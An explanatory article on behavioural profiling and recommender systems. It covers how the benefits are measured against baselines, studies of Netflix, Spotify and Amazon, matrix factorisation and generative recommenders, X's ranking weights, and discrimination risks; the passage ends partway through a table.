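# Benefits of behavioural profiling for users and platforms, and how they are weighed against discrimination

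## What behavioural profiling is and how its benefits are measured

Behavioural profiling means recording a person's past actions and using them to predict that person's interests or traits. Online services use these profiles to personalise the content each person sees, the order it appears in, and the ads. They make many of these choices with recommender systems, software that scores the available items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones.

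Suppose a hospital clerk picks up her phone. A music app plays her a mix heavy on acoustic guitar because she has finished songs like that and skipped others. A news page puts a story about rents above the football because she read two pieces on housing last week. Between the stories is an ad for a bookkeeping job, because she has lately been watching accounting lessons. If one company runs the app and the news page and also sells the ad space, it can choose the music, the story and the ad using a single record of her plays, clicks and searches.

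Google's *Privacy Policy* gives the example of someone who watches videos of guitar players on YouTube and may, depending on their settings, see an ad for guitar lessons on another company's site. Google uses the same activity for recommendations and search results. Google's help page *Understanding the basics of privacy on YouTube apps* confirms that one search and watch history can be used for both recommendations and ads. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, described targeting systems in social media feeds, video recommendations, adverts and search results, and argued that many online services would be harder to use without them.

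The clerk may well be glad of all three. But data that picks out a likely bookkeeper can also sort people by sex, race or age, and if a job ad reaches mostly men, fewer women hear about the job. The European Data Protection Board (2020), in *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users*, named job, housing and credit ads as areas where this could happen. Judging profiling therefore means weighing how large its benefits are and who receives them against the discrimination that the same data makes possible. Measuring the benefits has to come first because they are easy to mismeasure.

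### What a profile contains

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, classifies data by how a company obtains it. Provided data are what a user gives herself, such as the age she enters on her account, or an email address she gives to a shop that later uploads its customer list for the platform to match against its own accounts. Observed data come from her use of a service or device, such as what she viewed, liked or shared, where her phone was, and which outside websites she opened that carry the platform's tracking code. Inferred data are conclusions the company draws from the other two kinds, for instance that she is probably interested in a certain product. Behavioural profiling mostly uses observed data to produce inferred data. The user may never learn that an inference exists, so she may be unable to check it as she can check the age she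 entered.

The *General provisions* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) define profiling more broadly, as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences, interests, location, health, economic situation or performance at work. A score based only on a loan application form could qualify, even though it uses no observations of the applicant's behaviour.

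Google states that it does not show personalised ads based on sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health. This policy cannot by itself rule out discrimination because, as the European Data Protection Board noted, discriminatory effects can arise from data with no direct link to such a category.

### Who gains, and in what

At least six parties have a stake in what the clerk sees: the clerk as a user, the platform, the advertiser who pays to reach her, the publisher whose page carries the ad, the seller whose goods a shop recommends, and the creator whose song may come up next. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), a paper on evaluating recommender systems, groups them more coarsely into consumers, providers of items and the people behind the platform, with others upstream and downstream. It adds that evaluations have perhaps represented providers less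 well than consumers. Keeping the parties separate also helps analysts avoid counting a transfer as a benefit, which happens when they add up only the winners' gains. For example, if a playlist moves a listener from one guitarist to a rival, the rival gains streams that the other loses, and the platform may gain nothing.

The gains are also measured in different units. Engagement is how much people use a service, measured by clicks, streams, time spent and return visits. Satisfaction is how good users think the service or its content is, which researchers usually measure with surveys or infer from signs such as fewer product returns. Consumer surplus is the value people get from what they use or buy, minus what they pay for it. Revenue is the money a company takes in.

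If a shopper would pay up to £60 for headphones priced at £45, buying them gives her a surplus of £15. If the shop works out her limit from her browsing and charges her £60 instead, its revenue rises by £15 and her surplus falls to zero, but the number of clicks and sales stays the same.

Engagement can also rise when users are less satisfied. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users in one experiment very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so the bug would have looked like an improvement by those two measures alone. The numbers rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked more relevant next to bad results.

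The team responded by splitting monthly queries into three factors: the number of users, sessions per user, and queries per session. They argued that a search engine should try to raise sessions per user, since satisfied people come back, and keep queries per session low as long as people still complete their task. Sessions per user is a better measure, though people also return out of habit.

A platform can sometimes raise revenue without making its service worse for users. In another experiment, Bing added extra links to its ads, which raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement. The team then cut the average number of ads per query, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users.

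### Tests and models

Microsoft's figures came from an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a service and compares outcomes. Each user stays in the same group throughout. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the version they see, so the gap between their mean outcomes estimates the effect of the change. If listeners with a personalised mix average 52 minutes a day and listeners with a common chart average 50, the estimated effect of the mix is 2 minutes, or 4%. Analysts then calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and usually call the result statistically significant if the answer is below 5%. Comparing people who click on recommendations with people who don't is less reliable, because keen listeners are likely to click more and listen more anyway.

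Kohavi and colleagues point out that an A/B test cannot measure whether a better service would attract new users, because the design fixes how many users are in each group. Analysts also assume that users do not affect one another, which is doubtful in, say, a marketplace where both groups are buying from the same limited stock.

Often nobody has run the test one would want. A company may not care to give millions of paying customers a random homepage just to learn what the real one is worth. Researchers can then estimate the answer with a model, as Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, did for Netflix. They used 35 days of viewing by about two million US users in early 2025. For each user and day, every title gets a score, v, made up of two parts: how well the title fits what the user has watched before, and a bonus if Netflix displayed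 it prominently on the homepage. The chance that the user picks a given title is then

exp(v) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(v) over all titles),

where the 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day. Once they had estimated the tastes and the bonuses, the researchers could put different titles on the simulated homepage, recompute the chances, and see how many people would still watch something.

The effect of the recommendation itself is hard to measure because Netflix recommends titles that people would probably like anyway, so it is easy to mistake the viewer's own taste for an effect of the recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues relied on the remaining variation in what Netflix showed to otherwise similar users, which they attribute to random exploration that helps the system learn. They also checked their model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users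 each, in which Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts in viewing was 0.86. This is good support for the model's predictions about modest changes to the page, but a wholly random homepage is a much bigger change than any in the experiment, so the estimate for it depends heavily on the model.

### Personalised against what?

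The size of profiling's benefit depends on what it is compared with. A non-personalised baseline is what users would see without profiling, such as a bestseller list, a list ordered by an editor or a random order. For example, if users of a music service listen for 60 minutes a day under its personalised system, the benefit in listening time is the difference between 60 minutes and the time they would spend listening under the chosen baseline.

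| What the service could use instead | Minutes a day | Gain from the current system |
|---|---|---|
| A random order | 40 | 50% |
| A bestseller list | 50 | 20% |
| Last year's algorithm | 58 | about 3% |

The system is the same in every row, and all three percentages are correct. The bestseller list or an editor's choice seems the fairest baseline for measuring what profiling gives people, since a service that gave up profiling would be unlikely to show its catalogue in random order. The 3% from the comparison with last year's algorithm measures the effect of a year of engineering rather than the value of profiling, because that algorithm used profiles too.

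The Netflix estimates follow the same pattern. Engagement there means the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that it would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with a list of the most popular titles, and by 4% with a plain version of matrix factorisation, a method of predicting taste that Netflix was using about ten years earlier. The older method would therefore avoid two-thirds of the loss from switching to the popularity list. Stated as gains over each baseline instead of losses from the present system, the same results come to about 19%, 14% and 4%.

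The researchers think their figures are probably too low, because users would trust the recommendations less over time if they got worse. They decline to make precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to users.

Company announcements often omit the baseline. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) credited its recommendation systems with 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, but did not say in that statement what it was comparing them with. It was most likely comparing newer systems with older ones, which would put these figures in the bottom row of the table. The figures also measure only time spent, not whether people thought it was well spent.

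### Other ways to misread the figures

Counting clicks on recommendations overstates how many visits the recommendations cause. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper wanted winter clothes and might well have searched for a hat anyway. In nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people, about 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations. To estimate how many of these visits the recommendations caused, the researchers looked for products whose direct traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. For example, if a television mention sends 1,000 extra visitors to a book's page, and 30 of them click through to a second book whose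 direct traffic hasn't changed, the link causes about 3 visits for every 100 extra visitors.

Across more than 4,000 products with such jumps, at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. The estimate covers only one type of Amazon recommendation and users of one browser toolbar, and it measures page views rather than purchases. Still, Sharma and colleagues found that it agreed well with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by only 5 to 9%. Clicks can also overstate the benefit within a single page, because a "recommended for you" row can take clicks from the search box or the row below. The change in total use is therefore a better measure.

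Short tests can also mislead. Kohavi and colleagues compare the gains from the Bing bug to those of a shop that raises its prices, where revenue rises at first but customers later move to competitors. A test that ends before they leave records only the gain. Short tests can also understate benefits, since a listener may need months to grow fond of music that a recommender system introduced. The first few days are especially unreliable. Teams often see a trend in the first four days of an experiment and extrapolate from it, but the Microsoft researchers warn that in many cases the trend is not real.

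It also matters who did the study, because platforms hold the data and only they can run experiments across a whole service. Five of the six people who wrote the Netflix paper were employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. Their estimates may still be right, and they did publish an experimental check, but an outsider would need Netflix's cooperation to repeat the work. Companies can also choose which results to announce. According to Kohavi and colleagues, only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, so a company that announces only its successes can be truthful each time and still make the average change look better than it was.

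Academic authorship does not guarantee that research is independent of the platforms. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. The study did not test whether the articles' results favoured the companies. Articles with industry ties were over-represented in research on how users share misinformation, and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Declarations of no competing interests are an unreliable guide, since 42% of the 227 articles that made one had such a tie.

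## How a record of behaviour becomes a personalised ranking

When the clerk opens a feed, the service has to quickly pick a few dozen items out of thousands or millions. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, must handle more than 400,000 requests a second and answer each in under half a second, according to its engineers' *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). A large model can't examine every video that fast, so most services work in stages. They log what people do, select a smaller set of candidates, predict how the user would respond to each one, rank them, show the top of the list, and use the new responses to retrain the model.

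X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large service to trace through these stages because it publishes much of its code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the August 2026 release included the weights X gives to different signals. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs exactly this code.

### From log to list

Much of the log records things people do without thinking of them as feedback. For each video a person has recently watched, Kuaishou's model receives the video's length, how long the person played it, the time of day, the creator and the tags, along with any like, follow, comment, dislike or visit to the creator's profile. If someone leaves a one-minute video after three seconds, the log shows it even if they pressed no button. The equivalent on a feed of posts is dwell time, the number of seconds a person spends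 on a post before scrolling. Kuaishou's model also takes the user's age and gender as inputs.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced X's August code with the help of AI, describes how X then builds a feed. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others that a model finds elsewhere. It scores them, keeps 50 and displays 35. The spare 15 replace any posts that a later check removes. X also stores the scored candidates for three minutes, so someone who refreshes quickly may get much the same feed.

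### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation, Netflix's older method, is the simplest way to see how prediction works. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each song. Each filled cell holds a score for how much that user liked that song. Almost every cell is empty because each user has heard only a small fraction of the songs, and the method predicts the missing scores.

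The method gives each user u a short list of numbers, p_u, and each item i a list of the same length, q_i. The predicted score is the dot product of the two lists: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. Engineers don't decide what the numbers mean. A computer searches for the ones that minimise

Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + λ (Σ |p_u|² + Σ |q_i|²),

where r_ui is the recorded score, the sum of squared errors covers only the filled cells, and |p_u|² is the sum of the squares of a user's numbers. The squared error grows as predictions miss the recorded scores. The penalty, whose strength is λ, keeps the numbers small unless the records justify larger ones.

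Suppose the clerk and a colleague have scores from 0 to 5 that reflect how much of each song they usually play. The clerk has a 4 for a ballad and a 1 for a dance track, and she hasn't heard a certain remix. Her colleague has a 1, a 4 and a 3. One common way to fit the numbers is to hold the users' lists fixed while solving for the songs, then hold the songs fixed while solving for the users, and repeat until the numbers settle. If the clerk starts at (2, 1), her colleague at (1, 2), and λ is 1, solving for the songs gives these results:

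| Song | Fitted numbers | Clerk, recorded | Clerk, predicted | Colleague, recorded | Colleague, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballad | (1.5, 0) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dance track | (0, 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Remix | (0.5, 1) | none | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The remix's predicted score for the clerk is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, which ranks it below the ballad and above the dance track. Solving for the users next would move her coordinates to about (1.85, 0.46), further from the dance track.

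The penalty makes the predictions miss the recorded scores a little. It is included because only the colleague has heard the remix, and many pairs of numbers would reproduce his score of 3 exactly. Both (3, 0) and (−1, 2) do, but (3, 0) predicts a 6 for the clerk and (−1, 2) predicts a 0. With the penalty, the single best pair is (0.5, 1). Its squared error and penalty add up to 1.5, compared with 5 for (−1, 2) and 9 for (3, 0).

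X still finds candidate posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by taking the dot product of a list of numbers for the user and a list for each post, as helloai explains in *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*. The biggest change has been in how services compute the user's list.

### Reading a history in order

Matrix factorisation ignores the order of events. Two listeners who played the same songs equally often get the same numbers, even if one recently switched from ballads to lullabies and the other from lullabies to ballads, though they probably want different songs tonight.

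A sequence model takes a user's actions in order and recalculates the user's numbers from them. Zielnicki and colleagues used one in their study of Netflix. Each of about 7,000 titles has its own list of numbers, and the model summarises a viewer's history as a weighted average of the titles in it, with weights that depend on the context. Engineers call this weighting attention, and large language models use a more elaborate form of it. If a listener's last two songs were lullabies at (0, 2) and an older one was a ballad at (2, 0), weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would put her current taste at (0.4, 1.6), close to the lullabies. The Netflix model doesn't need to store a list of numbers for each viewer, so its size depends on the number of titles rather than the number of viewers.

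Kuaishou's model receives a user's last 20 videos and up to 256 that drew strong engagement, and it can also use a lifetime history of up to 100,000 videos. To make that history manageable, the software groups similar videos and uses one video to represent each group.

### Generative recommenders

Many sequence models score candidates one at a time, but a generative recommender produces the next item directly, much as a language model produces the next word. Kuaishou has billions of videos, far too many for a vocabulary, so its engineers give each one a short code. Software converts the caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames into numbers, placing videos close together if the same people tend to like them. It then sorts the videos into clusters. The first part of the code identifies the nearest cluster, and two more parts describe in finer detail how the video differs from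 the centre of that cluster. Videos with similar codes are alike, so what the model learns about one helps it recommend the others.

The resulting system, OneRec, generates codes for videos the user may want next. A separate reward model, trained to estimate how well a video will do with the user, can then select among them. By June 2025, OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's two main apps. In online tests, it raised time spent by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on the lighter version, compared with the staged system it was replacing. Without the reward model's selection, there was almost no gain. OneRec's running costs were 10.6% of the older system's, which may matter to Kuaishou as much as the increase in time spent. *OneRec* (2025) reports that an earlier version raised watch time by 1.68% in a test on 1% of main-page traffic.

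Other companies have found gains of similar size. *TGR* (2026) reports that Tencent's generative system raised click-through rate by 0.60% and reading time by 1.70% over two weeks. In advertising, Meta credits longer behaviour histories and twice as much training hardware with 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and just over 1% more conversions, such as purchases, on Instagram, according to its company post *2026* (2026). In a 10-day test in part of Kuaishou's local-services section, a model that reasons before it recommends raised revenue by an amount worth hundreds of millions of yuan a year, according to *OneReason Technical Report* (2026).

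*Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day test of a new generative recommender in autumn 2026 on the homepage of 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The new system increased the value of sales by 25.3% compared with a traditional recommender, but by only 3.4% compared with the generative system 1688 already had (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%).

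These are the companies' own tests, and they compare one profiling system with another, so they give little evidence of what users would lose without profiles. However, the technology is past the trial stage. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes a generative system that had spent over nine months in production, serving apps with an average of 400 million daily users.

### The ranking score

A feed also has to decide which kind of response it wants. The usual answer is a weighted sum:

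score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

P is the predicted probability that this user will take an action such as liking or replying, and w is the weight the platform puts on that action. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists 13 predicted actions in X's older code. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August 2026 release, including how many seconds a person will look at a post.

In 2023 X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369, according to a table that PostEverywhere, a software vendor, took from X's published file. By August 2026 a like was still 0.5, but a reply was 5 and a report was −234. The table below applies both sets of weights to three invented posts and leaves out all other actions.

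| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, 2023 | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about rents | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.280 | 0.110 |
| Photo of a dog | 20% | 1% | 0 | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| Insulting joke | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.051 | 0.016 |

Given identical predictions about the user, the 2023 weights rank the argument first and the newer weights rank the dog first. The joke would rank first under both if there weren't a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user reports it.

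*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's algorithm, treats the predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each response is worth. But according to comments in X's code, the weights also allow for how common each action is. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the ranking without a large weight. It is therefore wrong to say that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). The weights also multiply probabilities for one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes a post already has.

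Heavy negative weights can help users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that people can improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. The weight given to such marks has changed, and any published list of weights goes out of date quickly. X gave negative feedback a weight of −74 in 2023, according to PostEverywhere. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code, puts the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August 2026, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 a few weeks later. Over the same months the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" went from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

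X then adjusts the scores by rules that depend little on the individual user. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of theirs. Another step penalises posts that are too similar. X can also move posts around so that ads appear only beside suitable ones.

### When personalisation should beat a public ranking

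A service could skip most of this and show everyone the same list. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, used a mathematical model to work out how much people would lose. In the model, the value a person gets from an item is

u = (1 − ρ) q + ρ φ,

where q is the item's quality, which is the same for everyone, and φ is how well it fits that person. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fit. A public ranking tells people q. Personalised recommendations tell them φ as well. There are n people and n items, each person takes one item, and quality and fit vary independently along bell curves with spreads σ_q and σ_φ.

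With songs or films, any number of people can choose the same item. For large n, a perfect ranking then raises average value, compared with choosing blind, by (1 − ρ)σ_q × √(2 ln n). The last factor grows slowly with n because the best of many items tends to be better than the best of a few. Perfect personalisation adds a further

[√((1 − ρ)²σ_q² + ρ²σ_φ²) − (1 − ρ)σ_q] × √(2 ln n).

With flats or college places, an item that one person takes is gone for everyone else. The ranking then adds nothing to average value, and personalisation adds ρσ_φ × √(2 ln n). If both spreads equal 1, the gains in units of √(2 ln n) are:

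| Weight on fit (ρ) | Unlimited supply: ranking | Unlimited supply: personalisation on top | Limited supply: ranking | Limited supply: personalisation on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.80 |

When people mostly agree on what is good, a bestseller list gives them nearly everything that profiling could. Profiling's advantage over the list grows as their tastes diverge.

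An example helps explain the zeros. Three flats have quality scores of 9, 6 and 3, and three tenants need homes. Average quality is 6 however the flats are assigned. If all three tenants see the same ranking by quality, they all go after the best flat, and the first in the queue gets it. But if one tenant works near the lowest-scoring flat and another needs the ground floor, showing them the flats that suit them can raise the average benefit to tenants and shorten the queue for the top flat. The zeros depend on every flat finding a tenant. If there were spare flats, a ranking by quality could help people avoid the worst ones.

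Real profiles are imperfect, and the model allows for that. If the error in the estimate of fit is as large as the real variation in fit, personalisation keeps about 71% of its gain when supply is limited. When supply is unlimited, ρ is 0.5 and the ranking is perfect, it keeps about 54%.

When Besbes and colleagues let sellers set prices, buyers kept the added value only if there were more items than buyers. Otherwise, sellers took essentially all of it.

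The model does not estimate ρ for any real service. It also assumes that recommendations give honest information about what a person would value, but a score based on predicted replies and copied links only roughly approximates that. The comparison between rankings and profiling is therefore best read as showing what profiling could achieve if the platform's aims matched the user's.

### Where the method breaks

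A new song has no plays, so in matrix factorisation only the penalty affects its numbers, and the penalty is smallest when they are all zero. The song's predicted score is then zero for everyone. A new user's numbers are also all zero, so every song ties for that user. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

Systems usually handle new items by using their content. Kuaishou's codes are based partly on a video's words and pictures, so the system can apply what it learned from similar older videos to a new one. Zielnicki and colleagues handled new Netflix titles similarly, using descriptions and human labels. To give little-known posts and authors a chance, X's August code could move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around position 15 or 16.

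Increasing engagement can reduce the audience for new creators. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that time spent rose with a successor to OneRec, but views of cold-start videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou's main app and 36.7% on its lighter one. This trade-off may be avoidable. In Brazil, Kuaishou's app Kwai added a component that generates only cold-start videos and gave it a fixed quota. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that Kwai's cold-start measure rose by 2.09% and usage time by 0.37% over seven days. But Kwai also added components for watch time and sharing in the same test, so the quota's own effect on usage is unknown.

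New users are harder to make recommendations for because they have no content to analyse. A service can start with popular items or accounts they choose to follow. It can also use what they entered at sign-up, but if that is mainly age and gender, the first recommendations will probably reflect the averages for those groups.

Shared accounts cause a different error. If the clerk and her colleague used one login and its numbers settled midway between theirs, at (1.5, 1.5), all three songs in the earlier example would score 2.25. The system would have no basis for choosing a song for either person, even though both have clear tastes. A sequence model should work better, since the last few plays are a clue to who is listening.

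Feedback loops arise because the log mostly records responses to what the system chose to show. Suppose listeners would finish either of two songs 10% of the time. By luck, two of the first ten people who hear song A finish it, and none of the first ten who hear song B do. A system that always plays the apparent favourite will now play only A. Its estimate for A will drift down to 10%, but its estimate for B will stay at zero, so it will never play B again. Showing some items at random prevents this but makes a few recommendations worse in the short term.

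Tencent's engineers describe a milder form of the loop. After they fully launched their generative system, users' responses to its choices gradually entered the training data and made the model better at judging the kind of item it tends to pick. The engineers kept a group of users without the system to keep measuring its effect, and found that the gains lasted.

Creators also respond to the ranking. If predicted replies earn points, creators have a reason to write posts that fish for replies. According to Mick, X now labels such posts and says that predicted replies no longer count towards their ranking. Mick could not confirm from the public code that X had switched on this exclusion.

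## Music, podcasts and video

Nobody can browse millions of songs or thousands of films, so a streaming service that guesses people's tastes well should save them a lot of searching. In large studies at Spotify and Netflix, personalised recommendations led people to listen and watch more.

The value of the extra listening and viewing to users is harder to measure. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* explains that Amazon and Apple can learn how much people value a film from rentals and sales at different prices, whereas Netflix customers pay a flat fee for the whole catalogue. Someone who loves a series therefore pays the same as someone who half-watches it.

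### Spotify's podcast experiment

In spring 2019, Spotify wanted more of its music listeners to try podcasts. For two weeks, it showed a shelf of ten suggestions, "Podcasts to Try", second from the top of the app's home page. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results for 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify.

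Spotify randomly divided these people into two groups of similar size and showed both groups podcast suggestions on a shelf that looked the same. For one group, a neural network chose the suggestions by using each person's music history and demographic details to predict which podcasts they would follow. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

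The personalised suggestions raised podcast streams per user by 28.90% (±3.81 percentage points), from about 77 to about 99 streams per 1,000 users over the two weeks. The whole increase came from people who otherwise wouldn't have tried podcasts. The number of people who streamed at least one podcast rose by 36%, while those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

The control group had profiles too. If the clerk had been in it, she would have seen what other women of her age in her country listened to, whatever music she played. The 28.90% is therefore the gain from adding music history to a demographic profile. The gain over a non-personalised baseline, such as a single worldwide chart, would probably have been larger, assuming that age, gender and country help predict taste. The control list also openly sorted people by gender and age. The neural network used demographic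 details as well, so it didn't fully remove this sorting.

### Narrower listeners, more varied audiences

Holtz and colleagues also measured variety, using Spotify's 13 podcast categories. For each listener they calculated the Shannon entropy,

−Σ s ln(s),

where s is the share of the person's streams in a category. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0. Someone who divides their streams evenly between comedy and true crime scores 0.69, and an even split between three categories scores 1.10.

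Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy, which measures the variety in each person's listening, was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. But variety across users, measured by how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix, was 5.96% higher. Suppose a popularity list leads four people each to play half comedy and half news. If personalised suggestions lead two of them to play only comedy and the other two only news, each person's listening becomes narrower, but the four differ more from one another.

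The fall in diversity within users is less certain than the rise in streams. More people tried podcasts in the personalised group, so the listeners in the two groups are different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the effect on those who would have listened in either group, and still found a fall. However, a person who plays one podcast with one category always has an entropy of zero, and listeners in the personalised group streamed about 5% less each, which may explain some of the fall. Across all users, including those who played nothing, average entropy was 21% higher with personalised suggestions because more people played podcasts.

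The suggestions also increased streams that began outside the home page, for example from a search or the user's own library, by about 10%, even though the experiment had not changed those parts of the app. All these effects shrank quickly after the two weeks ended. But Spotify then removed the shelf for a while and later gave everyone the personalised version, so the follow-up can't show the effect of months of personalised suggestions. Four of the six researchers worked at Spotify.

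### Variety and subscriptions

Subscribers pay Spotify no more for an extra stream, so its value to the company depends largely on whether it helps keep them subscribed. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), most of them Spotify employees, examined what kind of listening is associated with staying subscribed. They used the plays of over 100 million subscribers in July 2019, along with records from the year before.

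Each song has a list of 40 numbers, calculated from 850 million playlists so that songs people often put together have similar numbers. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the songs they play and the average of those songs. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists of numbers are in direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. A high score therefore means narrow taste. For example, suppose songs had only two numbers, with ballads at (2, 0) and lullabies at (0, 2). Someone who plays only ballads would score 1, while someone who plays both equally would score 0.71, because their average is (1, 1).

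The researchers compared people who were about equally active in July 2018 and checked what they were doing a year later. The table gives approximate rates in percentage points above or below the average for all subscribers or all free users.

| Group in July 2018 | Outcome after a year | Narrow listeners | Varied listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers | Left Spotify | +30 | +5 |
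| Highly active subscribers | Left Spotify | +3 | −7 |
| Most active free users | Became subscribers | +3 | +38 |

For the great majority of people, the music Spotify selected was less varied than the music they chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over the year also moved away from Spotify's selections and towards their own playlists and searches. Spotify's selections here include charts and editors' playlists, so these differences aren't purely an effect of profiling.

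These results make an increase in streams harder to interpret. If personalised suggestions narrow what people play, and narrow listening makes them cancel, an experiment that counts streams for two weeks could look successful while the company loses subscribers. But nobody has shown that narrow listening makes people cancel. Anderson and colleagues point out that varied listening and a long subscription could both be signs of someone who loves music. Listeners' variety scores were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between one July and the next, as one would expect if variety is partly a personal trait. In that case, pushing a narrow listener towards more variety might do nothing to keep them subscribed. The podcast experiment also has limited bearing on music because it measured only the variety of podcasts.

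### Personalised playlists against popular ones

The same researchers ran a one-week test with a better baseline than the podcast experiment. About 540,000 people on Spotify's free version opened one of seven playlists, each covering a decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Each playlist has a pool of over 400 songs, from which software chooses 70 to 100 for each listener. One group got the most popular songs in the pool, a second got the songs closest to each listener's average taste, and a third got songs chosen by a neural network trained to predict which songs people would play to the end.

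| Comparison | Listeners | Songs streamed | Songs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to taste, compared with most popular | Varied | +10.03% | +4.71% |
| Closest to taste, compared with most popular | Narrow | +25.66% | +2.89% |
| Neural network, compared with closest to taste | Varied | +1.82% | +0.90% |
| Neural network, compared with closest to taste | Narrow | +1.30% | −9.76% |

Here the popular list was the same for every listener, so the first two rows do estimate the benefit of profiling over no profiling. The benefit was much larger for people with narrow tastes. This is consistent with the model by Besbes and colleagues, in which personalisation adds more when people care more about fit.

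Anderson and colleagues treat streams as a sign of satisfaction and skips as a sign of dissatisfaction. Skips rose when matched songs replaced popular ones, but by less than streams did, which suggests that people liked the matched songs more on the whole. In the last row, the neural network raised streams by only about 1% for narrow listeners but cut their skips by nearly 10%, an improvement that a count of streams would miss. Skips are an imperfect measure on the free version, however, because Spotify limits how many a person can make in an hour. The listeners had also already picked the decade, so the test doesn't measure how well Spotify can choose music for someone who has given it no hint.

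### What Netflix's recommendations add

The best evidence for Netflix is still the model by Zielnicki and colleagues. They estimate that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, 12% if it used a popularity list and 4% if it used matrix factorisation. These figures are unchanged in the June 2026 revision of their paper.

The 16% loss from filling most of the homepage at random may seem small partly because viewers in the simulation keep the "continue watching" row, which lets them return to a series they have already started. The researchers don't count that row as a recommendation, so their estimate is about finding new things to watch. A service that also lost track of where each viewer had stopped would probably lose more. The model also records only whether someone watched a title for a set number of minutes, so it doesn't distinguish a viewer who gave up on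 a film halfway from one who finished it.

The researchers then asked why people watch recommended titles so much more often than other people watch the same titles without a recommendation. Let A be the chance that an average viewer watches a given title, and T the chance for a viewer to whom Netflix actually recommends it. A subscript 1 means with the recommendation and 0 means without. The gap splits into three parts:

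T₁ − A₀ = (T₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − A₀) + [(T₁ − T₀) − (A₁ − A₀)].

The first part is selection, which arises because Netflix picks viewers who were more likely to watch the title anyway. The second is exposure, the effect of recommending the title to an average viewer. The third is targeting, the extra effect of the recommendation on the viewers Netflix picks. The numbers below, in viewers per 1,000, are invented but close to the published split.

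| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewer | 1 | 3 |
| Viewer Netflix picks | 16 | 30 |

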